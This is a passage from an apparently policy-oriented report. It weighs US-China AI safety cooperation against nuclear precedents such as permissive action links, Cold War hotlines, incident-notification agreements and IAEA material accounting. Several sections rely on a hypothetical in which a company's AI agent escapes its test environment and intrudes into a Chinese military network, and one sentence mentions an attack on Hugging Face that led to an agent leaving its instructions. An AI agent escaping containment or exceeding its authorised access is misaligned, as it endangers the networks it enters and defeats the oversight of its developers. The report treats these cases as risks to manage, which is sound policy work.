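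In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn, so a lack of interest was not the obstacle. He writes that the two countries cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. The missing ties were therefore mainly between people who worked on weapons. Exchanges between the weapons laboratories began only in 1994, on subjects such as storing and monitoring nuclear material, and ended five years later because of the uproar over the Cox Report.

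**Pakistan.** Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials feared that militants might steal one. Sanger and Broad reported that the United States spent almost $100 million over about six years helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The help included training, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The United States decided against sharing PALs, partly for legal reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear powers, but not Pakistan, and bars members from helping any other state to acquire nuclear weapons.

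The kind of help Pakistan received is consistent with Ding's theory. Americans could train guards without learning how a Pakistani warhead worked, but they would have needed that knowledge to fit the warhead with a lock.

**Russia.** After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists went unpaid for months, and the American and Russian governments worried about theft. The two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994. Scientists at their weapons laboratories already knew each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country had let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests, and the laboratory directors had exchanged visits in early 1992.

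The engineers agreed on security rules in advance and discussed general techniques rather than weapon designs. This let them cooperate on storing, monitoring and protecting warheads without revealing the most sensitive details. Relations between the governments worsened in the 2000s, and the work gradually ended.

### How far four cases can carry the conclusion

Ding's theory sorts all four cases correctly, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Picking two of the four at random as the successes would get every case right one time in six. A scholar who knew the outcomes before settling on a theory could beat those odds even if the theory were false.

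These cases have other possible explanations. Russia in 1994 was poor and no longer much of an enemy, and its badly guarded warheads were one of Washington's greatest fears, which might explain the cooperation even if trust between engineers played no part. Legal limits and the fear of higher readiness may be enough to explain the Pakistan case, and accusations of spying may explain how the China case ended. The United States was the helper in all four cases, so they don't show whether China would help a rival under the same conditions.

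Trust between engineers may also be partly an effect of policy. Weapons scientists need their government's permission to visit a foreign laboratory, and governments tend to give it when they already want to cooperate. The interviews and archives help because they can show whether people hesitated for the reasons the theory gives, but former participants might overrate how much their friendships mattered.

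Later experience with China suggests that ties between experts are useful but can't replace political support. Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that these projects built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists, and that one of the main topics was security against nuclear terrorism. The two governments had also opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing for official cooperation. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI, an American non-profit that helps run expert talks at the centre. Experts still met there in July 2026.

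The four cases make Ding's explanation plausible and refute the idea that a shared interest in safety always leads to sharing, but they don't show how much prior contact is necessary. They still support starting early, because contact requires little effort but takes years to become useful. RAND recommends some engagement with Chinese AI specialists now, even if it achieves nothing more than regular meetings and a restatement of what both sides already agree on. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

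AI has an advantage here because its researchers already know each other. Bucknall and colleagues cite figures showing that American and Chinese AI researchers write papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the Americans' main foreign partner, although most American work on safety still has no foreign co-author. However, these collaborators are mostly academics, and the people whose tacit knowledge matters most work at companies that guard their methods.

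### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and later became president of RAND, and the commission itself both called for a permissive action link for AI. The phrase can mean a lock that keeps unauthorised people from using a dangerous model, or any AI safety technology that would be worth giving to a rival. The second meaning is more useful, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run them without the lock.

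The comparison is limited because the United States had a working lock in 1962, whereas no AI developer has a comparable way to keep a capable agent within its instructions, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Washington has no finished device to give away for that danger, so the two countries would have to do research together. According to Ding's theory, this kind of cooperation depends most on trust.

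Many smaller safety measures can pass as general ideas, however. Almost every kind of AI safety work has one part that a person could explain in a speech and another that requires access to code, models or staff:

| Kind of work | What passes as an idea | What needs shared code, models or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of dangerous actions | Use a form of approval that agents can't produce | Testing whether a particular agent can get round it |
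| Protecting a model's weights | Require two people to approve any copy | Looking for gaps in a company's network |
| Incident reporting | A common definition and a deadline | The full records of an incident |
| Testing for dangerous skills | Which skills to test for, and when | The test questions, and access to the model |
| Reading a model's internal workings | The published methods | Using them on an unreleased model |
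| Verifying the use of chips | What inspectors should count | Designing tamper-proof hardware together |

The ideas in the middle column resemble the Soviet case. The US gives up almost nothing by sharing them, and the recipient can build its own version without worrying about back doors. Some have already reached China without any decision by the US government. For example, a Chinese developer can learn from OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face attack that test agents should not share a service they can all write to. An official channel adds little for lessons like this, except perhaps by convincing the other side that the advice is sincere.

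Most of the difficult safety work is in the right-hand column. A developer can follow a general rule to test models for hacking skills and still not know how to find skills that a model is hiding. Learning to find them may take months of work with a particular model, alongside people who have done it before.

Ding's criterion shows how easily a method can spread, but not whether spreading it would be wise. Bucknall and colleagues give an example that spans the two columns. Researchers found that adding the instruction "think step by step" to a prompt made language models much better at many tasks. The instruction is very easy to share, and evaluators use it to measure the most a model can do, but it also makes the model more capable for anyone who uses it. A government therefore has to assess separately how easily a method spreads and how much harm it could do once shared.

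### Which areas carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues examine the second question in four areas of technical work. *Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, for example that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power. *Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. *Infrastructure* includes shared computers and software for safety research. *Evaluations* measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

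They then ask whether cooperation in each area could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a back door.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
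| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

One paper concludes that protocols and verification are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't rule out the other two. Protocols are the best suited because they mostly record what everybody already knows. The main danger is that countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

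Verification suits cooperation with an adversary because the parties can limit it to claims agreed in advance. An inspector who confirms that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset learns less than one who tries to discover which data the developer used. The inspector may still see unrelated things in a data centre, such as its security systems. A rival that helps to design the verification equipment could also build in a way to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would also address the recipient's fear of back doors.

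Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about biological weapons. Joint testing may also require giving a rival access to the model. But the risk varies widely within each area. Testing whether a model produces biased answers reveals few secrets, and software that runs tests can be shared without the sensitive questions. Partners could use shared computers to train harmful models as well as to do safety research, although each could more easily see what the other was doing on them.

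These ratings are the judgment of 22 researchers and cover only the risks, since Bucknall and colleagues say they did not set out to compare the benefits. The reasons a form of cooperation is low-risk are often reasons its benefit is small. For example, a protocol that contains only what both sides already know may get them to act on that knowledge, but it can't teach them anything new. Choosing by risk alone would therefore tend to favour the cooperation that achieves least. Verification is more promising than its second place suggests, because it could make possible agreements that neither government would otherwise trust.

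RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation. It suggests that the United States and China instead discuss risk management, red lines for dangerous capabilities and lessons from running a safety institute. It adds that the United States could also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols and disagree mainly about verification. Bucknall and colleagues have the better argument on verification, at least for methods that don't depend on the details of either side's chips, because RAND warns about technical help only in general terms and doesn't identify any secret that such work would reveal.

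### When a safety method makes the model better

RAND cautions above all that many methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which make it easier to build advanced AI with fewer chips. This helps a country under American export controls.

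The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make models both safer and more useful. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). A lead of two points means about an 88% chance.
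3. The developer adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty if it drifts too far from its original behaviour.

RLHF teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, which can make it both more likely to refuse dangerous requests and more useful. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RLHF works for any set of preferences. RAND notes that a developer could use it to promote freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

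A PAL keeps the safety benefit largely separate from the weapon's power, but a helper can't share the safety part of RLHF without sharing the rest. It could share only examples of refusals and withhold examples of good answers, but the recipient could supply those itself. RLHF also strengthens the seatbelt objection, because armies and power companies will want to use a model that reliably follows instructions.

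Whether to share RLHF is no longer a practical question, because the method is public and Chinese companies use it. The question will arise again for whatever replaces RLHF. Supporters of sharing often say that a rival's researchers would soon discover the method anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

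Whether the rival would soon discover the method itself matters less to the decision than either side suggests. The decision depends more on whether sharing would do the helper more good than harm until then. Suppose a method lowers the chance of a serious accident in the rival's country from 1% to 0.5% a month, and such an accident would do the helper 100 units of harm. Sharing then spares the helper an expected 0.5 units a month. If it also strengthens the rival enough to do the helper 0.8 units of harm a month, sharing is a bad idea. That remains true whether the rival would discover the method in six months or in one, because earlier discovery shortens the benefit and the harm equally.

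Some effects don't fit this calculation. The political damage at home comes all at once, and so does the benefit of engineers working together for the first time. An accident might also be irreversible, whereas a country can usually regain a lost lead. This favours sharing a method that greatly reduces the risk of losing control of an AI system, even if it also improves performance a little. A government that fears its rival would have good reasons to wait before sharing a method like RLHF, which improves performance a lot and has an uncertain effect on the worst accidents.

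### What the United States and China had exchanged by late 2026

The US and Chinese governments had promised to talk about testing, but there was no public sign that they had exchanged any methods. When they agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, they promised in their statements only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks that continued through mutual mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

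The American aim became more specific in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention an exchange of testing practices among the results, but it reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week.

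Testing is one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. But "best practices" could range from a list of skills worth testing for to the tests themselves. The list would be as easy to share as the idea of a PAL was in 1962, and the two governments could exchange it at a single meeting. To exchange the tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, they would need engineers who trust each other, and their official dialogue on AI was only a few months old at the end of 2026.

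## Hotlines, notification and other agreements to prevent misunderstanding

Rivals who don't trust each other enough to share engineers or test questions can still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union made several such agreements during the Cold War, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI.

Specialists call such a step a confidence-building measure. It is usually voluntary, and it makes a rival's actions easier to interpret. Arms control, by contrast, limits the weapons themselves. The 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20 needed inspectors because a hidden missile would have given an advantage to a side that cheated. A hotline leaves both sides as well armed as before, so there is little to inspect and governments can agree to one while they are still hostile.

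### Four Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach the White House. To save time, Khrushchev later announced on public radio that he would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype line. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to work. Operators tested the line every hour.

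Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy launched aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so the Soviets could check his explanation against what the aircraft did. The hotline made communication faster, but messages could still be hostile or untrue. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, the Soviet premier used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter received a Soviet explanation of the invasion of Afghanistan over the hotline and didn't believe it.

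The September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off one of their nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its warning screens, or signs of interference with its warning systems, if these could lead to war, and to give advance notice of any missile test that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. Little is publicly known about whether either side ever sent an emergency report. After the false alarm of November 1979 became public, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain about the danger, which suggests that Washington had not reassured Moscow first.

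The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 was meant to reduce dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships. The ships followed each other closely, and captains sometimes tried to scare the other side off. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It set no minimum distance between ships, which the negotiators left to the captains' seamanship. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review each incident. The meetings continued in the early 1980s, when most other military contacts had stopped, and officers on both sides credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer. It didn't prevent deliberate ones. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two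 American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow said the American ships had no right to be there.

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. Leaders kept the hotline for emergencies, and the centres have sent many thousands of routine notices, such as announcements of missile tests and the data that arms treaties required. According to the Kremlin, Russia used its centre in November 2024 to warn the United States that it would fire a new type of missile at Ukraine, about half an hour before the launch. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, and the warning helped American officers interpret what their sensors were about to detect.

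### Why these agreements worked where they did

It is hard to show that any of these agreements prevented a war. A missile warning leaves too little time for diplomacy, so none of the four false alarms described earlier ended because someone called the other side. The agreements probably did more to make false alarms less likely than to resolve them.

Three features of the nuclear case helped these agreements work. Governments owned the weapons, so they usually knew about a test or an accident before anyone else. The recipient could often check a message, for example by seeing whether a test missile went where the notice said it would. And people regularly used the centres and attended the naval meetings to deal with small matters, so both sides already knew the routine when a message came in a crisis. Without such a routine, a notice may never reach the right people, as happened in Russia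 before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995.

A government that knows about a danger may still keep quiet. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that obliges members to report nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. The convention applies mainly to civilian reactors, which makes it a closer precedent for agreements on commercial AI than the missile agreements are. But other countries could detect the radiation without being told about the accident, whereas a copied AI model or a quiet intrusion may leave nothing for them to detect.

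### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they set no procedure for checking compliance with this principle or reporting a breach.

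Official talks between the two leading AI powers then stopped for more than two years, a gap Xiao (2026) finds remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the presidents met in Washington and agreed to make the dialogue permanent and set up a channel for AI incidents.

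The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings differ in ways that matter more as the subject gets closer to weapons:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next session by November | An AI dialogue, next session in November |
| The channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Human control, November 2026 | Humans involved in any military decision that uses AI | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |

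The first difference is over what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout. If officials read the American wording literally, an accident with an ordinary model might not count as an incident. Nobody seems to intend that, but a reporting agreement needs a single definition of a reportable incident.

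The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. After the presidents met there on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, reported by AsiaOne, he also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the promise but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes to Xi only a general statement that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China may well accept Bessent's version, since its diplomats have said elsewhere that weapons should stay under human control. But no joint text settles which decisions the promise covers or what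 a human has to do to be "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it will work.

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's mentions a separate session, and the presidents' own discussion of AI, in a meeting that lasted about an hour, may have been the promised exchange. These accounts also do not say that the incident channel is working. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. The presidents' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit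 in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, because it would not slow AI development in either country, change the balance between them or include any verification or enforcement. By that standard, it only has to make each side's behaviour more transparent and unintended escalation less likely. Lonergan thinks the Cold War record offers some guidance on whether it will, but warns that both the politics and the technology are different now. This test is fairer than asking whether the channel will end the AI race, but it is still demanding. The Cold War agreements specified what to report and who would receive it, and so far neither has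 been made public for the AI channel.

### A test case for the channel

The channel would be of obvious use in the accident imagined earlier, in which an American company's agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese military network, perhaps a supply network.

A government that loses a bomber can report it at once, but Washington would learn of this intrusion only if the company noticed it and decided to tell someone. Australia waited almost three months for OpenAI's warning, so the channel also needs a domestic rule requiring developers to report quickly, and an official who knows what to do with the report. Lim and Kok point out that the plans leave out the private sector.

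From there the warning would go to Bessent and to He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic policy. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that, by several accounts, the channel was at first just an open line between these two men, with no permanent technical staff. Senior officials can reach their presidents, but He Lifeng would also have to get the message to the officers defending the network before they acted, the step that failed in Russia in 1995. The AI talks also began inside the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the channel when it is needed. The two militaries are working separately on a crisis communication agreement, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says they promised to speed up. After an intrusion into a military network, the same message would probably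 have to go through both channels.

Nobody has published a threshold for using the channel. If officials have to report every odd thing an agent does abroad, the other side will soon stop reading the alerts, but if they have to report only disasters, the warning will come after the damage. The 1971 agreement sensibly based its test on whether an incident could lead to war. An AI version could base its test on which system the agent entered instead of how much harm it did, so that any unauthorised entry into the other country's military, nuclear or government systems, or into essential services such as power grids, would count. A company can usually tell what kind of computer its agent reached much sooner than it can tell what the agent did there or how the owner will react.

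The time limit has to start when the company discovers the intrusion, because it can't report one it hasn't noticed. A sensible rule might require the company to send a short notice within a few hours that an agent got out, with details of where it went and how to block it, and to provide the full records later. OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack suggests that better monitoring would shorten the delay between an intrusion and the notice more than faster communication would.

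The Chinese would also need a reason to believe the notice. In the earlier example, the analysts began by putting the chance that a government was responsible at 95%, and a denial did nothing to lower it. A report made before they have found the intrusion is much stronger evidence of an accident, since most attackers don't want to alert their victims. If developers discover and report half of real accidents before the victim notices, and governments report 2% of deliberate attacks that early, such a report lowers the chance to about 43%. If the company also hands over test records as convincing as those in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 4%.

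| What the Chinese analysts receive | Chance of a deliberate attack without records | With convincing records |
|---|---|---|
| A denial after they find the intrusion | 95% | 49% |
| An early report, where 2% of attackers send one | 43% | 4% |
| An early report, where 20% of attackers send one | 88% | 28% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an early report can be much stronger evidence than a late one and that the records matter in every case. They also depend on the assumption that the records are hard to forge. Outside investigators who were free to speak to both governments would make that assumption safer.

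### Alibis and admissions

The last row of the table covers the risk that a government could use the channel to create an alibi. If early reports are persuasive, a government has a reason to send one along with a deliberate attack, and the more often governments do this, the less anyone will believe an honest report. The Chinese analysts could still limit the damage by using the report to help stop the intrusion and waiting for the records before deciding who was to blame. The alibi would also be hard to reuse, because a country whose agents kept escaping into the same kind of military network would look either dishonest or incompetent.

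Reporting an accident also reveals sensitive information. Chinese officials would learn from the notice about the escaped agent that an American company has a model capable of breaking into a defended network, and that its containment failed. They could try the same method on the company's other systems. Admitting the accident might also bring lawsuits, stricter regulation and criticism at home. An admission by China might have the same effects there, and Chinese officials have their own reasons not to embarrass their superiors. Similar fears probably contributed to Moscow's silence after Chernobyl.

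An agreement can make reporting less damaging to the country responsible by requiring it to disclose less. The victim needs to know which accounts or machines the agent used and how to shut it out, but not how the model was trained or which weakness let it escape. Staying silent is also riskier if the victim is likely to find out anyway, because the country would then have to explain both the intrusion and the delay. The incentive to report is therefore strongest for conspicuous accidents in well-defended networks and weakest for hard-to-detect ones that the victim may never discover. Those hard-to-detect accidents may be the most dangerous, because the victim could find one months later, during a crisis.

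### When nobody answers

The record of hotlines between Washington and Beijing is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks this has to do with Chinese decision-making, in which junior officers can't act on their own initiative and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

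The objection is strong, and better equipment would not resolve it. It is strongest for an accident that starts in China, because a Chinese official would have to send the first message before the leadership had decided what to say. It is weaker in the test case above, where the Americans are reporting and need the Chinese only to read the message. The 1963 hotline carried written messages, so it could be useful even when nobody replied for hours. A reply that takes two days might still arrive before anyone retaliates over a supply network, though probably not over an early-warning network.

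Leaders could avoid the delay by approving the response in advance. They could agree that a designated office will acknowledge every alert within an hour and pass it to the network's defenders, without commenting on who was responsible. A duty officer might be able to send this acknowledgement, since it does not commit the leadership to anything. Regular practice would also show each side whether the other's office works, as the hourly tests did for the hotline.

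Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to work out such details. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and company representatives would take part. The proposal is modelled on the 1998 US-China agreement on military safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren regard the regular talks under that agreement as evidence that such dialogues can last if the meetings are frequent, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But those talks stopped when relations worsened, which is when an AI dialogue would be most needed. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

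Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that, without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, a promise between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

Defenders of the channel mostly accept these limits. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He wants named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so the two sides can establish the facts early. In the same article, the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani calls the channel easily achievable but doubts it will do much to slow the competition. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, thinks both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders. A Chinese expert named Teng points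 out in China Daily that Washington and Moscow worked together on nuclear risks while they competed fiercely.

They are right that hostility is the reason for having a hotline. The Soviet comparison is weaker evidence that China will use it. Moscow had agreed to specific duties and assigned people to carry them out, yet it still sometimes used the hotline for threats. China has so far publicly agreed only that a channel should exist. A hotline costs little to set up, so it is worth having even if it helps in just a few cases, as long as neither side relies on it so much that it neglects to contain its own agents.

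### Disease reporting as an alternative model

Yang thinks people are wrong to judge the channel against the nuclear hotline. A hotline between two capitals suits nuclear weapons because a few states own them, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. Most AI risk doesn't fit this description, since companies and individuals all over the world use the same models. Yang would rather treat AI risk like a pathogen, which can appear anywhere and spread before a government has decided what to do.

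The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has accepted, show what a notification agreement would involve. A government has to assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours of learning about it. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also act on reports from doctors or the press and ask the government to confirm them.

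This has much of what the AI channel lacks, including a written threshold, short deadlines and a first warning that doesn't have to come from an embarrassed government. It would also reach countries other than the United States and China, such as Australia in June 2026. An AI equivalent could collect reports from companies and security researchers and send the same warning to everyone at risk.

But governments have broken the rules on disease as well, and honest ones have suffered for following them. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa. An AI developer that expects a ban or a lawsuit after every report will hesitate to report. Openness also carries a risk that is mostly specific to AI. A published virus sequence helps laboratories everywhere develop tests and vaccines,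 but a published account of how an agent broke into a network also helps attackers decide where to try next, at least until the owner has fixed the flaw.

Disease reporting is also a poor substitute for a hotline when two nuclear powers need to know each other's intentions. A WHO notice describes what is spreading and where. It isn't designed to convince a general that an intrusion into a command network was an accident, and a general deciding whether to retaliate would want to hear from the other government directly. A broad warning system therefore suits a flaw that affects thousands of companies, while a private line suits an escaped agent in a military network. If an agent spread through civilian systems into a military one, officials would need both and would have to decide which warning to send first, since a public alert about the flaw could reach the Chinese officers before the private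 explanation did.

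## General-purpose AI and openly released models

Hotlines, coded locks and threats of sabotage work only when a known government or company is in charge of the dangerous technology. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody is in charge of the model. The same general-purpose model can also help a bank find flaws in its own software or help a thief find them.

### Two kinds of dual-use

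People call both nuclear technology and AI dual-use, but in different senses. A power station and a bomb are different objects that need the same material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. To get from reactor fuel to a bomb, a government has to enrich the uranium further or extract plutonium from used fuel. Either takes time and special equipment.

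An AI model does not need to be converted before it can be used for harm because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, no separate "mode" divides peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps a business write mass emails can just as easily write disinformation for a network of fake accounts if a user asks it to.

Descriptions of a hard line between civilian and military nuclear work slightly overstate the contrast with AI. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. France extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, for civilian fuel. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and there is no similar test for how harmful a model's next user will be.

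The difference matters for the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most members gave up the bomb and in return kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States aims to prevent proliferation through nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. A developer can't publish only the peaceful capabilities of a general-purpose model. The closest equivalent to supplying fuel is hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers send it requests. The customers get most of the benefit, but the developer can cut them off.

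### Why copying defeats material accounting

The IAEA checks that countries aren't secretly turning civilian material into weapons. Plant operators record all the nuclear material that they receive, ship and store, and their government reports the totals. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material to check the records, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The central calculation is simple:

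material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg. If inspectors find only 511 kg, 9 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

Nuclear material accounting has known weaknesses. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kg without anyone doing anything wrong, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. They can also miss material that a government never declares. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and the world learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. But accounting can expose a false declaration, as it did in 1992, when samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated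 plutonium more often than it had admitted.

Nuclear material accounting works because removing plutonium from a plant reduces the plant's stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors also couldn't set a significant quantity, since one copy is enough to make a million more. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

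The seals and cameras have a better counterpart, which is monitoring how much data leaves the machines that store the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If those machines can send out no more than a megabyte a second, copying the model takes at least eleven and a half days, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing the transfer. This helps only while the developer is trying to keep the weights private.

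### What an open release gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the protections that a developer permanently loses by publishing a model's weights, including monitoring, control over access and the ability to withdraw the model. Release also changes how many people have the technology and whether anyone could retaliate against them. Each of these changes removes something that a nuclear measure depends on.

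| What release gives up | Nuclear measure that depends on it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Taking unsafe weapons off alert or refitting them | A corrected version that users may ignore |
| Central locks | PALs | Trained refusals, which users can often remove |
| Monitoring of users | Inspection of declared sites | Detecting attacks at the victim's end |
| A small set of actors | Hotlines and arms treaties | Agreements among the few developers of leading open models |
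| An address for retaliation | Second-strike deterrence | Police work against individual attackers |

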